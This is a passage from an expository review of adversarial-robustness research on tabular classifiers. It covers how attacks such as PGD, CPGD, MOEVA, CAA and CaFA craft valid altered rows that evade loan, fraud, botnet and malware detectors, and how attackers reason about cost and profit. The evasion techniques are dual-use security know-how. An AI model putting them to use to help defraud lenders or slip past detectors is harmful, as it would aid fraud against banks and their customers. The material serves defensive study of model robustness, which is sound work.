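Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, instead fix a perturbation budget and report the robust test error, which is 100 percent minus the robust accuracy on all test rows. Their most dramatic result on tabular data is on the breast-cancer dataset, where they let every column change by up to 30 percent of its range. The error of an ordinary ensemble of stumps, which are decision trees with a single split, rose from 2.9 to 98.5 percent. With robust training, the robust error was 10.9 percent.

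The table below takes results for normally trained boosted trees from both papers and asks who could make the changes.

| Dataset | What a row describes | Reported weakness | Who could change the numbers, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | Tumour sample | Error rises from 0.7 to 81.0 percent with a budget of 0.3 (Andriushchenko and Hein) | Laboratory staff or an intruder; possibly fraud or sabotage |
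| diabetes | Patient | Error rises from 22.7 to 55.2 percent with a budget of 0.05 (Andriushchenko and Hein) | The same people; the patient only for self-reported answers |
| cod-rna | RNA sequence | Error rises from 3.4 to 37.6 percent with a budget of 0.025 (Andriushchenko and Hein) | Whoever supplies the sequence; no obvious motive |
| covtype | Patch of forest | Answer becomes wrong at an average distance of 0.061 (Chen and colleagues) | Someone with access to the map data; no obvious motive |
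| HIGGS | Simulated particle collision | Answer becomes wrong at an average distance of 0.014 (Chen and colleagues) | Someone with access to the simulation's output; no obvious motive |
| webspam | Web page | Answer becomes wrong at an average distance of 0.024 (Chen and colleagues) | Spammers who write the page; profit |

Only webspam has an obvious attacker who already controls the object. Even there, we cannot tell from a distance of 0.024 whether a working spam page with those numbers exists. An attacker is conceivable for the medical datasets, but would need write access to the records and a reason not to falsify the result itself. The breast-cancer budget is also so large that the right answer may change, because a sample that differs by 30 percent of the range in every measurement could well come from a different kind of tumour.

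The way Andriushchenko and Hein compute the robust error of stumps shows how much control they assume. Each stump looks at one column, so they can find the worst change for each column separately and add up the results:

min y·F(x + δ) = Σₖ min y·Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ), with every |δₖ| ≤ ε.

Here F is the ensemble's score, Fₖ is the part that depends on column k, and y is the correct class, written as +1 or −1. If the sum is above zero, no permitted change can make the model misclassify the row.

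Suppose a row has a margin of 1.0 and three columns, and the worst changes to those columns lower the margin by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Together they bring it to −0.2, so the row counts as vulnerable. But if a laboratory measures the last column and the attacker cannot change it, the lowest possible margin is 0.1 and no attack exists. Chen and colleagues mention that each column could have its own budget, and a fixed column would then get a budget of zero. They used one budget for all columns for simplicity.

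### Whether a test needs an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to tests like these when researchers present them as security work. They argue that such work must describe a plausible attacker and connect the description to at least one real system. The description should cover what the attacker wants, what they know about the model, which inputs they can produce, and whether they must start from a given input or can choose one, as a fraudster can choose an old account.

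Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that papers used to motivate research on small changes to inputs, and kept finding easier attacks. In the best-known scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a hospital intruder can take the easier route of falsifying the diagnosis instead of the tumour measurements.

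They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model misclassifies an ordinary input. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack more likely to succeed. On the diabetes data, Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees reduced the robust test error from 55.2 to 35.7 percent but raised the ordinary error from 22.7 to 27.3 percent. By these figures, the robust trees make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 19 percent of rows come from an attacker who always finds the worst change, which is implausible for a diabetes clinic. The breast-cancer data showed no such trade-off, as both kinds of tree had an ordinary error of 0.7 percent.

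Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He pointed out that an attacker cares about how easy an error is to find and repeat, as well as how common errors are. A model with a slightly higher ordinary error rate could therefore be safer if its errors are hard to exploit. He did agree that tests should approximate the conditions in which people will use the model.

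One can also defend these tests without assuming an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an error found by optimisation is still an error and worth removing if possible, and their criticism does not cover research that makes no security claim. Andriushchenko and Hein give both adversarial changes and "worst-case measurement error" as reasons for their work. They also note that the field had no established tabular datasets for comparing robust models.

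This defence is strongest when the result is a proof. If a patient's row is certified for a budget of 0.05, no combination of measurement errors up to that size will change the model's answer, so the guarantee is useful to a hospital even if it doesn't expect an attack.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because it shows that some harmful combination of errors exists but not how often it occurs. Suppose the combination requires an error in a particular direction in each of the eight diabetes columns, and each column is equally likely to err up or down, independently of the others. All eight errors would have the required directions in about one patient in 256, and they would also have to be large enough. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments in which random changes affected models less than deliberately chosen ones. A single budget for all columns also describes measurement error poorly,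 because a clinic usually knows a patient's age exactly and their blood pressure only roughly.

The results from Chen and colleagues and from Andriushchenko and Hein are therefore good evidence that ordinary trees can be sensitive to small changes and that robust training makes them less so. These results are weak evidence about fraud, because a fraudster may control two columns completely and the rest hardly at all.

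Later methods for training trees can account for such differences. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), the TREANT method lets users write rules for what an attacker can do, and GROOT lets them limit how far the attacker can move the features. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020), which introduced GROOT, also added a setting for cases where attackers supply only a fraction of the inputs. A lender could use limits like these to hold a verified income fixed and let the requested amount vary widely, and could train the model on the assumption that most applicants are honest.

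## Making an altered row valid

Limits on single columns do not stop an attack from producing a row whose columns contradict each other. Suppose an attack lowers the loan amount in an applicant's row from 12,000 to 11,000 but leaves the monthly instalment unchanged. Each number is ordinary on its own, but the lender's software calculates the instalment from the amount and would never produce both in the same row.

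### The rules a row has to obey

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small language for writing four kinds of feature-space constraints.

| Kind of rule | Example | Usual way to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed columns | The attacker cannot change the account's opening date | Leave the column out of the attack |
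| Ranges | A packet count is never negative | Move the value back to the nearest limit |
| Types | A connection count is a whole number; a protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP | Round the number; choose one category |
| Relations between columns | The instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term | Penalise, recompute or solve |

Categorical features need special care because models usually receive them in one-hot form, with a separate column for each possible value, a 1 in exactly one column and 0 in the others. A gradient step might change TCP, written (1, 0, 0), to (0.7, 0.4, 0.1), which describes no protocol. Setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 turns it back into TCP. An attack that makes this correction after every small step may therefore never reach UDP, even if UDP would fool the classifier.

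Relations are the hardest rules to keep, since a change to one column forces changes in others. In the loan data that Simonetto and colleagues use, the instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

At 1 percent interest a month over 36 months, the monthly instalment is 398.57 on a loan of 12,000 and 365.36 on a loan of 11,000, so an attack that lowers the amount has to lower the instalment too. Other relations are looser. For example, a web address is at least as long as the hostname inside it.

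A rule in this language compares two expressions made of columns, constants and basic arithmetic. A tester can join several rules with "and" or "or". An expression can also use a column's original value, so a tester can require that a count never fall below that value.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) states the task in a general form. Each rule j becomes an inequality gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ, and the attacker looks for the smallest change δ, measured by L2 distance, that makes the classifier err while x + δ satisfies every inequality. An equation, such as the one for the instalment, becomes two inequalities, one for each direction.

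### An eleventh connection

Imagine a botnet detector that receives three numbers about a computer's traffic in one minute: 10 connections, 500 bytes per connection and 5,000 bytes in total. The total must equal the product of the other two. A gradient attack raises the total to 5,200 because a higher total makes the traffic look harmless to the detector. The row is now invalid, because 10 × 500 is still 5,000.

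Raising the number of connections to 10.4 would satisfy the multiplication, but the number of connections must be whole. Using 11 connections and changing the total to 11 × 500 = 5,500 makes the row valid, but it now differs from the row the attack found, so the attacker has to query the classifier again. Ten connections of 520 bytes each would also make the row valid and keep the total at 5,200.

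Whether the sender can produce the traffic in the repaired row depends partly on who runs the server. If the attacker runs both the infected computer and the server it talks to, the attacker can open an eleventh connection and send exactly 500 bytes over it. If someone else runs the server and the monitor counts bytes in both directions, the attacker doesn't control the length of the reply. An extra connection also adds packets and may change how long the computer is active. The three-column row omits these side effects, but a detector with columns for them would record them.

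### Attacks that take the rules into account

Simonetto and colleagues first tried ordinary PGD on two neural networks, one for loans and one for botnet traffic. On the botnet data, every altered row fooled the classifier, but none obeyed the rules. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid row near each altered one. The solver repaired all the botnet rows, but the classifier then recognised them all as botnet traffic. For most loan rows, the solver found no valid row within the perturbation budget. Repairing rows after the attack can undo it, so later methods account for the rules during the search.

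*FENCE* (2019) does this by sorting dependent columns into families. At each step it picks the column with the largest gradient, changes it, and updates the other columns in its family. If the result breaks a rule, the method adjusts the change until the row is valid. In the network example, the three columns form one family. When the attack raises the number of connections to 11, it sets the total to 5,500 before the next step.

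This resembles what a sender does, because a sender opens connections first and the totals follow from them. Dyrmishi and colleagues, in their work on adversarial hardening, count FENCE among the attacks that handle the widest range of constraints. Simonetto and colleagues object that its published code is too closely tied to botnet data to be reused elsewhere without major changes.

Their own first attack, Constrained PGD or CPGD, works on any table whose rules the user can write down. It turns every rule into a penalty, which is zero if the row obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. An equation has the penalty |left side − right side|, so the row with 5,200 bytes has a penalty of |5,200 − 10 × 500| = 200 before any rescaling. For "A or B", the penalty is the smaller of the two, because satisfying either is enough. CPGD subtracts the sum of the penalties from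 the loss that PGD tries to raise:

L′(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over all rules ω.

A step now improves the objective only if it raises the classifier's loss by more than it raises the penalty for broken rules. The weakness of this method is that penalties can conflict. Suppose a second rule requires total bytes to equal packets times bytes per packet, which is currently 5,400. The first rule's penalty pushes the total of 5,200 down towards 5,000, the second's pushes it up towards 5,400, and the two gradients cancel. The botnet data has 360 relations between columns, and CPGD produced no valid evasion there.

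Their second attack, MOEVA, uses a genetic algorithm and needs no gradients. It pursues three aims at once: a low score for the malicious class, a small distance from the original row and a total penalty of zero. The steps are as follows:

1. Fill a population with copies of the original row, which already obeys every rule.
2. Combine pairs of rows by swapping a stretch of columns between them.
3. Change some of the mutable columns at random, within their ranges and types.
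4. Keep the rows that no other row beats on all three aims, and go back to step 2.

Suppose three altered botnet rows lie equally far from the original. Row A has a malicious score of 0.30 and a penalty of 200, row B has 0.60 and no penalty, and row C has 0.70 and a penalty of 50. B has a lower score and a lower penalty than C, so the search discards C. It keeps both A and B, because A has the lower malicious score and B is valid. Later generations may combine A's low score with B's validity. A child might also inherit values that don't fit together, such as 11 connections from one parent and a total of 5,000 bytes from the other, and the penalty then makes it less likely to survive.

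The table shows the percentage of original rows for which each attack on the neural networks reached its goals. "Valid" here means the row obeys the rules and stays within the perturbation budget.

| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fools the model | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fools the model | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
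| CPGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only the columns headed "both" measure successful attacks, and they can't be calculated from the other two. Simonetto and colleagues also attacked a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, with a method that ignores the rules. On the botnet data, the method found valid rows for 79 percent of the originals and misclassified rows for 13 percent, but no row was both valid and misclassified. MOEVA succeeded for 5.4 percent of the originals on the botnet data, and for 31.9 to 41.5 percent against random forests on the loan, malware and web address data.

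### Combining speed and thoroughness

MOEVA is slow, so *Constrained Adaptive Attack* goes back to using gradients, with an improved version of CPGD called CAPGD. CAPGD starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. Each step also includes part of the previous one. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point near it, in case the first run leads to a region with only invalid rows.

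CAPGD's most useful addition is a repair after every step. If a rule defines one column by a formula, CAPGD recomputes that column from the others. For example, if a step leaves the network row with 11 connections of 500 bytes and a total of 5,200, the repair sets the total to 5,500, and the next gradient starts from a consistent row. The repair only helps with rules that define a column by a formula, so CAPGD still relies on the penalty for a rule such as "at most 1,500 bytes per packet".

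On the loan data, CPGD left the robust accuracy of a network called RLN at its normal 68.3 percent, while CAPGD lowered it to 0.2 percent. On the botnet data, CAPGD made no difference to any of the five architectures tested, and their robust accuracy stayed above 95 percent.

CAA, the combined attack, tries CAPGD first and runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails. The two complement each other, since across all the experiments only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows and only MOEVA succeeded on 953. CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy of any tested attack in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, and it needed up to five times less computation than MOEVA by itself.

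The experiments count an invalid altered row as correctly classified. This is sensible if a validity check would reject the row, but it means that robust accuracy can be high either because the model resists the attack or because the attack failed to find valid rows. The botnet data suggests that the second happens often. RLN's robust accuracy was 94 percent with 100 rounds of search, below 40 percent with 200, and zero with 1,000. Allowing larger changes made little difference. Two of the other networks, TabTransformer and STG, resisted even the longer search.

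Simonetto and colleagues had already tried to use this difficulty as a defence by inventing more rules. They took two important columns and added a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. The attacker must keep the new column consistent with the others. With these columns, MOEVA's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero against the botnet network and from 97.5 to 80.4 percent against the loan network, but rose from 5.4 to 6.6 percent against the botnet forest.

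Such a rule would not constrain a real attacker, because the defender's software computes the new column from whatever the attacker submits, so the column is always consistent. MOEVA has trouble with the rule because it searches for the column's value instead of computing it. An attack that recomputed the column after each change would never break the rule. The fall to zero may therefore reflect the limits of the search more than the safety of the botnet detector.

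### Learning the rules from data

These attacks all need someone to write the rules, but *CaFA* (2025), from Tel Aviv University and eBay, finds them automatically. It uses a technique from database research to find denial constraints, which are rules that forbid combinations of values that never occur in a table. In a traffic log, for example, it might find that no row has fewer total bytes than bytes per connection.

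CaFA then uses TabPGD, a version of PGD adapted to tables, to search for a row that the classifier mislabels. A solver changes the result to satisfy the mined rules, and CaFA limits how many columns may change. In tests on three datasets and two architectures, CaFA found more rows that were both valid and misclassified than earlier attacks did, with smaller changes to fewer columns.

This result may differ from the failure of PGD with a solver described above because the two experiments used different data, rules and first stages. Repairing a row is easier for a solver if the first stage has left most of it unchanged. CaFA has trouble with large rule sets. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) considered it for their experiments in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* but rejected it because their datasets had too many constraints for CaFA's mining step.

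Database researchers judge a set of mined rules by whether it is sound, meaning it accepts genuine rows, and complete, meaning it rejects impossible ones. CaFA's rules did better on these measures than those in earlier work, but they may still reject some genuine rows and accept some impossible ones.

Suppose somebody mines the rules for the network example from a week of office traffic in which no computer opened more than 40 connections a minute. The mined rules may forbid 41, although any computer can open that many. And if the mining program only compares columns with each other and with constants, it can't produce the rule that total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection. The mined rules may then allow a row with 10 connections of 500 bytes and a total of 5,200.

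### Benchmarks and foundation models

*TabularBench* introduced a public benchmark that tests models with CAA. It covers five use cases (loans, phishing addresses, intensive-care patients, botnet traffic and malware) and more than 200 models, and it discards altered rows that break the known rules. Djilani and colleagues report that every deep tabular model in their experiments was vulnerable.

Djilani and colleagues extended these tests to two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which they tested against models from TabularBench. Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on a huge number of synthetic tables. A user then gives it a few thousand labelled rows from their own table along with a new row, and the model predicts the new row's class without further training.

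The table shows the percentage of critical-class rows that each model classified correctly before and after CAA. The critical class is rejected loans, phishing addresses, or patients who died.

| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
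| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| STG (neural network that selects its columns) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models did about as badly as boosted trees and much worse than STG. The search budget mattered here too, since raising MOEVA's search from 50 to 200 rounds on phishing addresses more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models.

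Attacks through a substitute model can also work. Djilani and colleagues altered loan rows to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, and TabICL then classified only 8.8 percent of the same rows correctly, slightly fewer than when they attacked it directly. Results varied widely between pairs of models. TabPFNv2 still correctly classified 90 percent of phishing rows altered to fool VIME.

They also tested a defence that leaves the foundation model's weights unchanged and replaces some of the user's labelled rows with attacked versions. On the loan data, it raised robust accuracy from 9.9 to as much as 41.2 percent.

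This comparison leaves out two of the five TabularBench datasets, botnet and malware, because they have more than the 500 columns the foundation models accept. The results therefore cover loan forms, web addresses and patients, but not the two cases with the most complicated objects.

### What researchers call realistic

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. The paper tests it on a network intrusion detector with two numerical inputs, the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets, and two categorical inputs, the protocol and the connection state.

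One of the attacks, HopSkipJump, was designed for images and needs only the classifier's predictions. Without rules to keep the rows valid, it changed the detector's prediction on 81.8 percent of them, but it used impossible values, such as 247,739 in a one-hot column that can hold only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues rounded the values in whole-number columns and forced each categorical feature back to a single category, the rate fell to 42.9 percent.

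AURORA also reduces the weight of altered rows that lie too far from the original. The limit is

2C + the sum of the medians of the numerical columns,

where C is the number of categorical features. The 2 comes from one-hot encoding, since switching a category changes two entries: one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The limit here was about 4.03, and the unrestricted rows had a typical distance of 147. After the adjustment, their rate of 81.8 percent counted as 0.12 percent.

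The detector scored 73 even in the worst case against the unsuitable attacks, most of whose results AURORA discounted, but 13 against attacks suited to tables. The tool labels the first score "robust" and the second "not robust". A user who ran only the unsuitable attacks would have trusted a detector that a simple attack could fool on 89 percent of rows in less than a second.

The checks Silva and colleagues ran do not show that the restricted rows are valid and realistic, as they call them. The typical row from the restricted HopSkipJump attack had a distance of 4.0, which is the distance from changing both categories. With two categorical features the limit always exceeds 4, so AURORA accepts a row that switches to another protocol and another connection state at once. The checks do not test whether the new protocol and state are compatible. For example, a row could describe a UDP connection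 that ended in a TCP reset. Both categories are legal, but no such connection can exist because a reset is a TCP signal. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between columns to future work.

Other papers make similar claims in passing. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use CaFA on three tabular datasets and write that it "ensures input validity", but CaFA can ensure only that the rows obey the rules it has mined.

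The review of 53 papers by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows how much the meaning of such words varies. They found that 44 papers deal with feasibility in some form:

| Kind of constraint | Papers that address it |
|---|---|
| Types and ranges | 38 |
| Fixed columns | 33 |
| Relations between columns | 28 |
| All of these | 13 |

Even the 28 papers on relations differ in how strictly they enforce them. Nineteen use explicit rules, which most of the researchers wrote by hand. Thirteen use less direct methods, usually a generative model meant to learn the relations as it learns what typical rows look like. These models often fail to learn the relations, and the review cites an experiment in which up to 99 percent of generated rows broke the rules. Only 11 of the 53 papers consider whether an altered row would look plausible to a person, and only 6 consider whether it keeps its original meaning,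 for example whether malware remains malicious.

### Valid rows without real objects

A row can satisfy all the known constraints on its features and still match no real object. This gap is widest for malware. Simonetto and colleagues identified seven relations between columns in their malware data. One requires the number of named imports marked as present to stay below the total number of imports. Many rows satisfy all seven relations but match no working program. Simonetto and colleagues say an advantage of MOEVA is that checking constraints removes the need to rebuild and test the sample. That would be true if the constraints captured everything a program needs. MOEVA's 39.3 percent success rate against the malware forest is measured on feature vectors, and nobody built a program from any of them.

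Missing rules make a model look weaker than it is, and false rules make it look stronger. Suppose an attack reports valid evasions for 60 of 100 botnet rows. If 20 of these pair UDP with a TCP reset, which is impossible, only 40 are valid. If another 30 rows can evade only with more than 40 connections, and a mined rule wrongly forbids that, the true number is 70. The two errors partly cancel out in the reported 60.

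A tester can catch false rules by checking them against genuine rows set aside before mining, since a rule that a genuine row breaks must be wrong. Missing rules are harder to find because a log of genuine traffic contains no impossible rows to learn from. In the network example, the surest test is to open the eleventh connection and read what the monitor records.

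## Cost and gain in place of small distance

Most of the attacks in these tests had to produce a valid row close to the original. In a table, requiring closeness can rule out changes that cost almost nothing and allow expensive ones. A loan applicant can move an appointment from Monday morning to Friday afternoon for almost nothing, although this changes two columns a lot. A slightly better credit score is a small change in the table but may cost thousands.

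Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that tests on tables should limit what an attacker spends rather than the distance between the original and altered inputs. Their example is a fraud detector with two columns, amount and device, and a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether raising the amount to $201 is imperceptible, and the question hardly makes sense for a switch from Android to iPhone. With one-hot encoding, every switch between devices has the same distance, even if one takes a click and another requires a new phone.

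A fraudster may not care whether a change is imperceptible. If a payment of $2,000 gets through as easily as one of $201, the fraudster will prefer the larger one, however large the change looks in the table. A test that counts only successes gives the two payments equal weight, although one is worth about ten times as much.

Kireev and colleagues trace the idea of limiting attackers by cost to papers from 2005 and 2006. They say researchers largely abandoned it for mathematical distances after discovering how easily small changes fool image classifiers.

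### Two kinds of attacker

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for any feasible row x′ that the classifier F gets wrong:

F(x′) ≠ y, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The function c gives the cost of turning row x into row x′, for example in dollars. Unlike a distance, it can assign a cost to changing a category, and it can make raising a value cost more than lowering it.

A utility-bounded attacker also considers what the attack brings in. The utility is the gain minus the cost,

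u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if it reaches a chosen margin τ. If the changes do not affect the gain, this amounts to a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each row. The strategic classification model of Hardt and colleagues also subtracts a cost from a gain, but there acceptance is worth the same to everyone.

Suppose a fraudster can get past a detector only by spending $300 to disguise the device. The table shows which payments each test would classify as open to attack.

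| Payment | Profit after the disguise | Fixed budget of $250 | Fixed budget of $300 | Utility-bounded, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$100 | No | Yes | No |
| $2,000 | $1,700 | No | Yes | Yes |

The $250 test misses the profitable attack because its budget excludes the disguise. A $300 budget includes that attack, but also one that would lose money. If the bank tests 900 payments of $200 and 100 of $2,000, all of which the detector normally flags, robust accuracy is 100 percent with the $250 budget and zero with the $300 budget. Against the utility-bounded attacker, it is 90 percent, and the remaining attacks would earn $170,000 in profit.

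Other researchers had also included gain. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe CoEvA2, a 2020 attack on credit scoring that is designed to obtain a larger overdraft and meet three other aims, but its users have to weight the aims by hand. In this literature, "cost" does not always mean money. Djilani and colleagues describe CaFA as "cost-aware", but it limits changes to columns.

### Searching by price

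Kireev and colleagues treat the search for an attack as a graph search. Each node is a feasible row, and an edge joins two rows that differ in one column. Each edge has the cost of that change, and the costs along a path add up. The search restricts continuous columns to a grid of values, so it can miss an evasion that lies between two grid points. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

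The Universal Greedy algorithm repeatedly makes the change that moves the score furthest in the attacker's favour per dollar. Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 0.80 and the detector flags anything above 0.50. A new email address costs $1 and lowers the score by 0.05, a new card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.10, and a disguise costs $300 and lowers it by 0.45. The algorithm selects the email address first, then the card, then the disguise, for a total of $321, although the disguise alone would have lowered the score to 0.35 for $300.

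Uniform-cost search avoids this waste by examining rows in order of total cost, but it takes much longer. On the neural network TabNet, the greedy evasions cost on average only 3 percent more than the cheapest ones. Across all three types of model, the average excess was 80 percent, although the median was zero. A few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum.

### Prices for bots, payments and home loans

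Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and priced the changes themselves, partly from darknet markets.

| Dataset | Rows | Some of the assumed costs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts, human or automated | 2.5 cents to change likes per tweet; $2 to change the number of replies | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS | 600,000 card payments | 10 cents for the device type; 20 cents for the email domain; $20 for the card type | Payment amount |
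| HomeCredit | 300,000 home-loan applications | 10 cents for the weekday; $1 per extra dollar of income; $1,000 for the level of education | Loan amount |

Under one assumption about credit scores in HomeCredit, an applicant can pay $10,000 to share the credit of someone with a perfect rating, which halves the gap between their score and a perfect one. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 then costs as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75, although the change is one fifth the size.

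On IEEECIS, a $10 budget was enough to evade detection for 45 percent of the payments, averaged over three models. The share rose to 57 percent with $30 and 68 percent with unlimited money. On TwitterBot, attacks with unlimited money evaded detection for 87 percent of accounts, but the share fell to 22 percent when the attack had to at least break even. At these prices, most of the evasions that an ordinary success rate counts would lose money.

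TabNet did worst on the card payments. Nearly all of the payments could get past it, at an average profit of $125. The average profit on HomeCredit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this figure counts the whole loan as gain, as if the borrower never repaid any of it.

These are still feature-space attacks, but each change has a price. Kireev and colleagues avoided columns that depend on each other and submitted no payments or applications. They also did not require the right answer to stay the same, because they regard any affordable way past the classifier as a threat. That makes sense for a stolen card, but when a home-loan applicant's income has really risen, the test may count a correct approval as a successful attack.

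### Defences with one budget for everyone

A defender can start by ignoring every column that the attacker can change. On TwitterBot this lowered accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 percent, so Kireev and colleagues saw no point in testing anything more elaborate there. Accuracy fell from 75.5 to 68.5 percent on IEEECIS and from 68.0 to 55.6 percent on HomeCredit, where guessing gives about 50 percent. A more complicated defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than this one.

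The experiments on these two datasets tested adversarial training. Cost-bounded training uses attacks with the same budget for every row, while utility-bounded training sets each row's budget by the attacker's gain from it, and so concentrates on the valuable rows.

Cost-bounded training worked against cost-bounded attackers who spent no more than the defender had assumed. It also reduced the success of profit-seeking attackers on IEEECIS. However, the model trained with a budget of $30 lost so much accuracy that ignoring the columns was the better choice. On HomeCredit, the training hardly helped against profit-seekers. Some of the trained models, such as the one trained with a budget of $4,000, gave them a higher average profit than the undefended model did.

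Kireev and colleagues conclude that such training can weaken a model against these attackers. Their evidence is indirect, because they average the profit over successful attacks only. Suppose three attacks on an undefended model earn $100, $100 and $1,000, an average of $400. If training stops the two small ones, the average rises to $1,000 although the total falls from $1,200 to $1,000. A higher average therefore shows that the remaining attacks are the more valuable ones, a serious failing in a defence, but attackers may still earn less in total.

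Utility-bounded training reduced the success rate and profit of profit-seeking attackers on both datasets. On HomeCredit, training against attackers who want at least $1 million lowered their success rate by 40 percent without affecting accuracy. It also helped against cost-bounded attackers, although cost-bounded training worked better when their budgets were small.

The main experiments hold the gain fixed, so the fraudster cannot raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 as in the opening example. When Kireev and colleagues allowed such increases on IEEECIS, at a cost of $1 per extra dollar, utility-bounded training still did better than no defence. But stricter training no longer reliably gave a more robust model. They suggest this is probably because the training had assumed a fixed gain.

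### Measuring resemblance instead

Other researchers still require attacks to be hard to notice and have tried to define what that means for tables. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) introduced LowProFool, which mostly changes the less important columns, where an expert is less likely to look. Kireev and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their cost model, the case where changing a more important column costs more.

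*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties of imperceptible attacks. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measures four of them, and a lower value on each means a less noticeable attack.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Proximity | The L2 distance between the original and the altered row |
| Sparsity | How many columns changed |
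| Deviation | How often altered rows are statistical outliers, given how the columns normally vary together |
| Sensitivity | The size of each change relative to the column's usual spread, so that moving a column that hardly varies counts heavily |

They ran five attacks from image research against four types of model on eleven datasets. Three of the attacks, including PGD, limit the largest change to any column. The other two, DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, search for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that alters the model's answer.

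The first three attacks usually fooled the models more often but altered the rows more. On Adult, a dataset of census records, all or nearly all of their altered rows were outliers, compared with 20 to 46 percent for DeepFool and 14 to 34 percent for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack made very small changes but often failed to fool the model. He and colleagues judge DeepFool the best compromise.

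Part of this result follows from the set-up. The first three attacks could move every column by up to 30 percent of its range, and the simplest of them always uses the full allowance, whereas DeepFool stops as soon as the model's prediction changes.

The overall ranking also depends on the harmonic mean that He and colleagues use to combine the four metrics. They chose it so that one bad value would stand out, but a harmonic mean is most sensitive to low values, and here low values are good. For example, an attack with values of 0.02, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 has a harmonic mean of 0.07, while one with 0.3 on every metric has 0.3. The first attack would count as much harder to notice, although it does worse on three of the four metrics.

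None of the four metrics involves a person looking at a row. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that even a slightly higher income can raise suspicion if it no longer fits the applicant's job or declared expenses. Deviation comes closest to capturing this kind of mismatch because it accounts for how columns vary together.

### When resemblance pays

Resemblance to normal records matters only if someone or something checks for it. If a bank's analysts see only the payments that the classifier flags, they never see a payment that evades it. Resemblance matters more if staff also inspect a sample of accepted payments, if a second system looks for outliers, or if a loan officer reads every application.

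In such cases resemblance can be part of the attacker's calculation. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from being caught. A fraudster will then pay more to look normal as long as the extra expected gain exceeds the extra cost. Suppose analysts review every $2,000 payment and stop 90 percent of those with a $300 disguise. The expected gain is $200, so the attack loses $100 on average. If a better disguise costs $500 and analysts stop only 20 percent of the payments, the expected gain is $1,600 and the attack makes $1,100 on average.

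In an attack on fraud detection, Cartella and colleagues similarly adjusted the distance to reflect how likely a person is to inspect each change, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. This requires knowing what reviewers look at, which an outside attacker may have to guess.

### When the defender does not know the costs

A bank has to guess what fraudsters pay, though the fraudsters themselves know roughly. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on these costs. If the assumed cost of every change is at or below the true cost, any attack within a real attacker's budget also falls within the test budget. A model that withstands every attack within the test budget will therefore withstand the real ones too. Against attackers who seek a profit, the defender also needs an upper bound on the gain.

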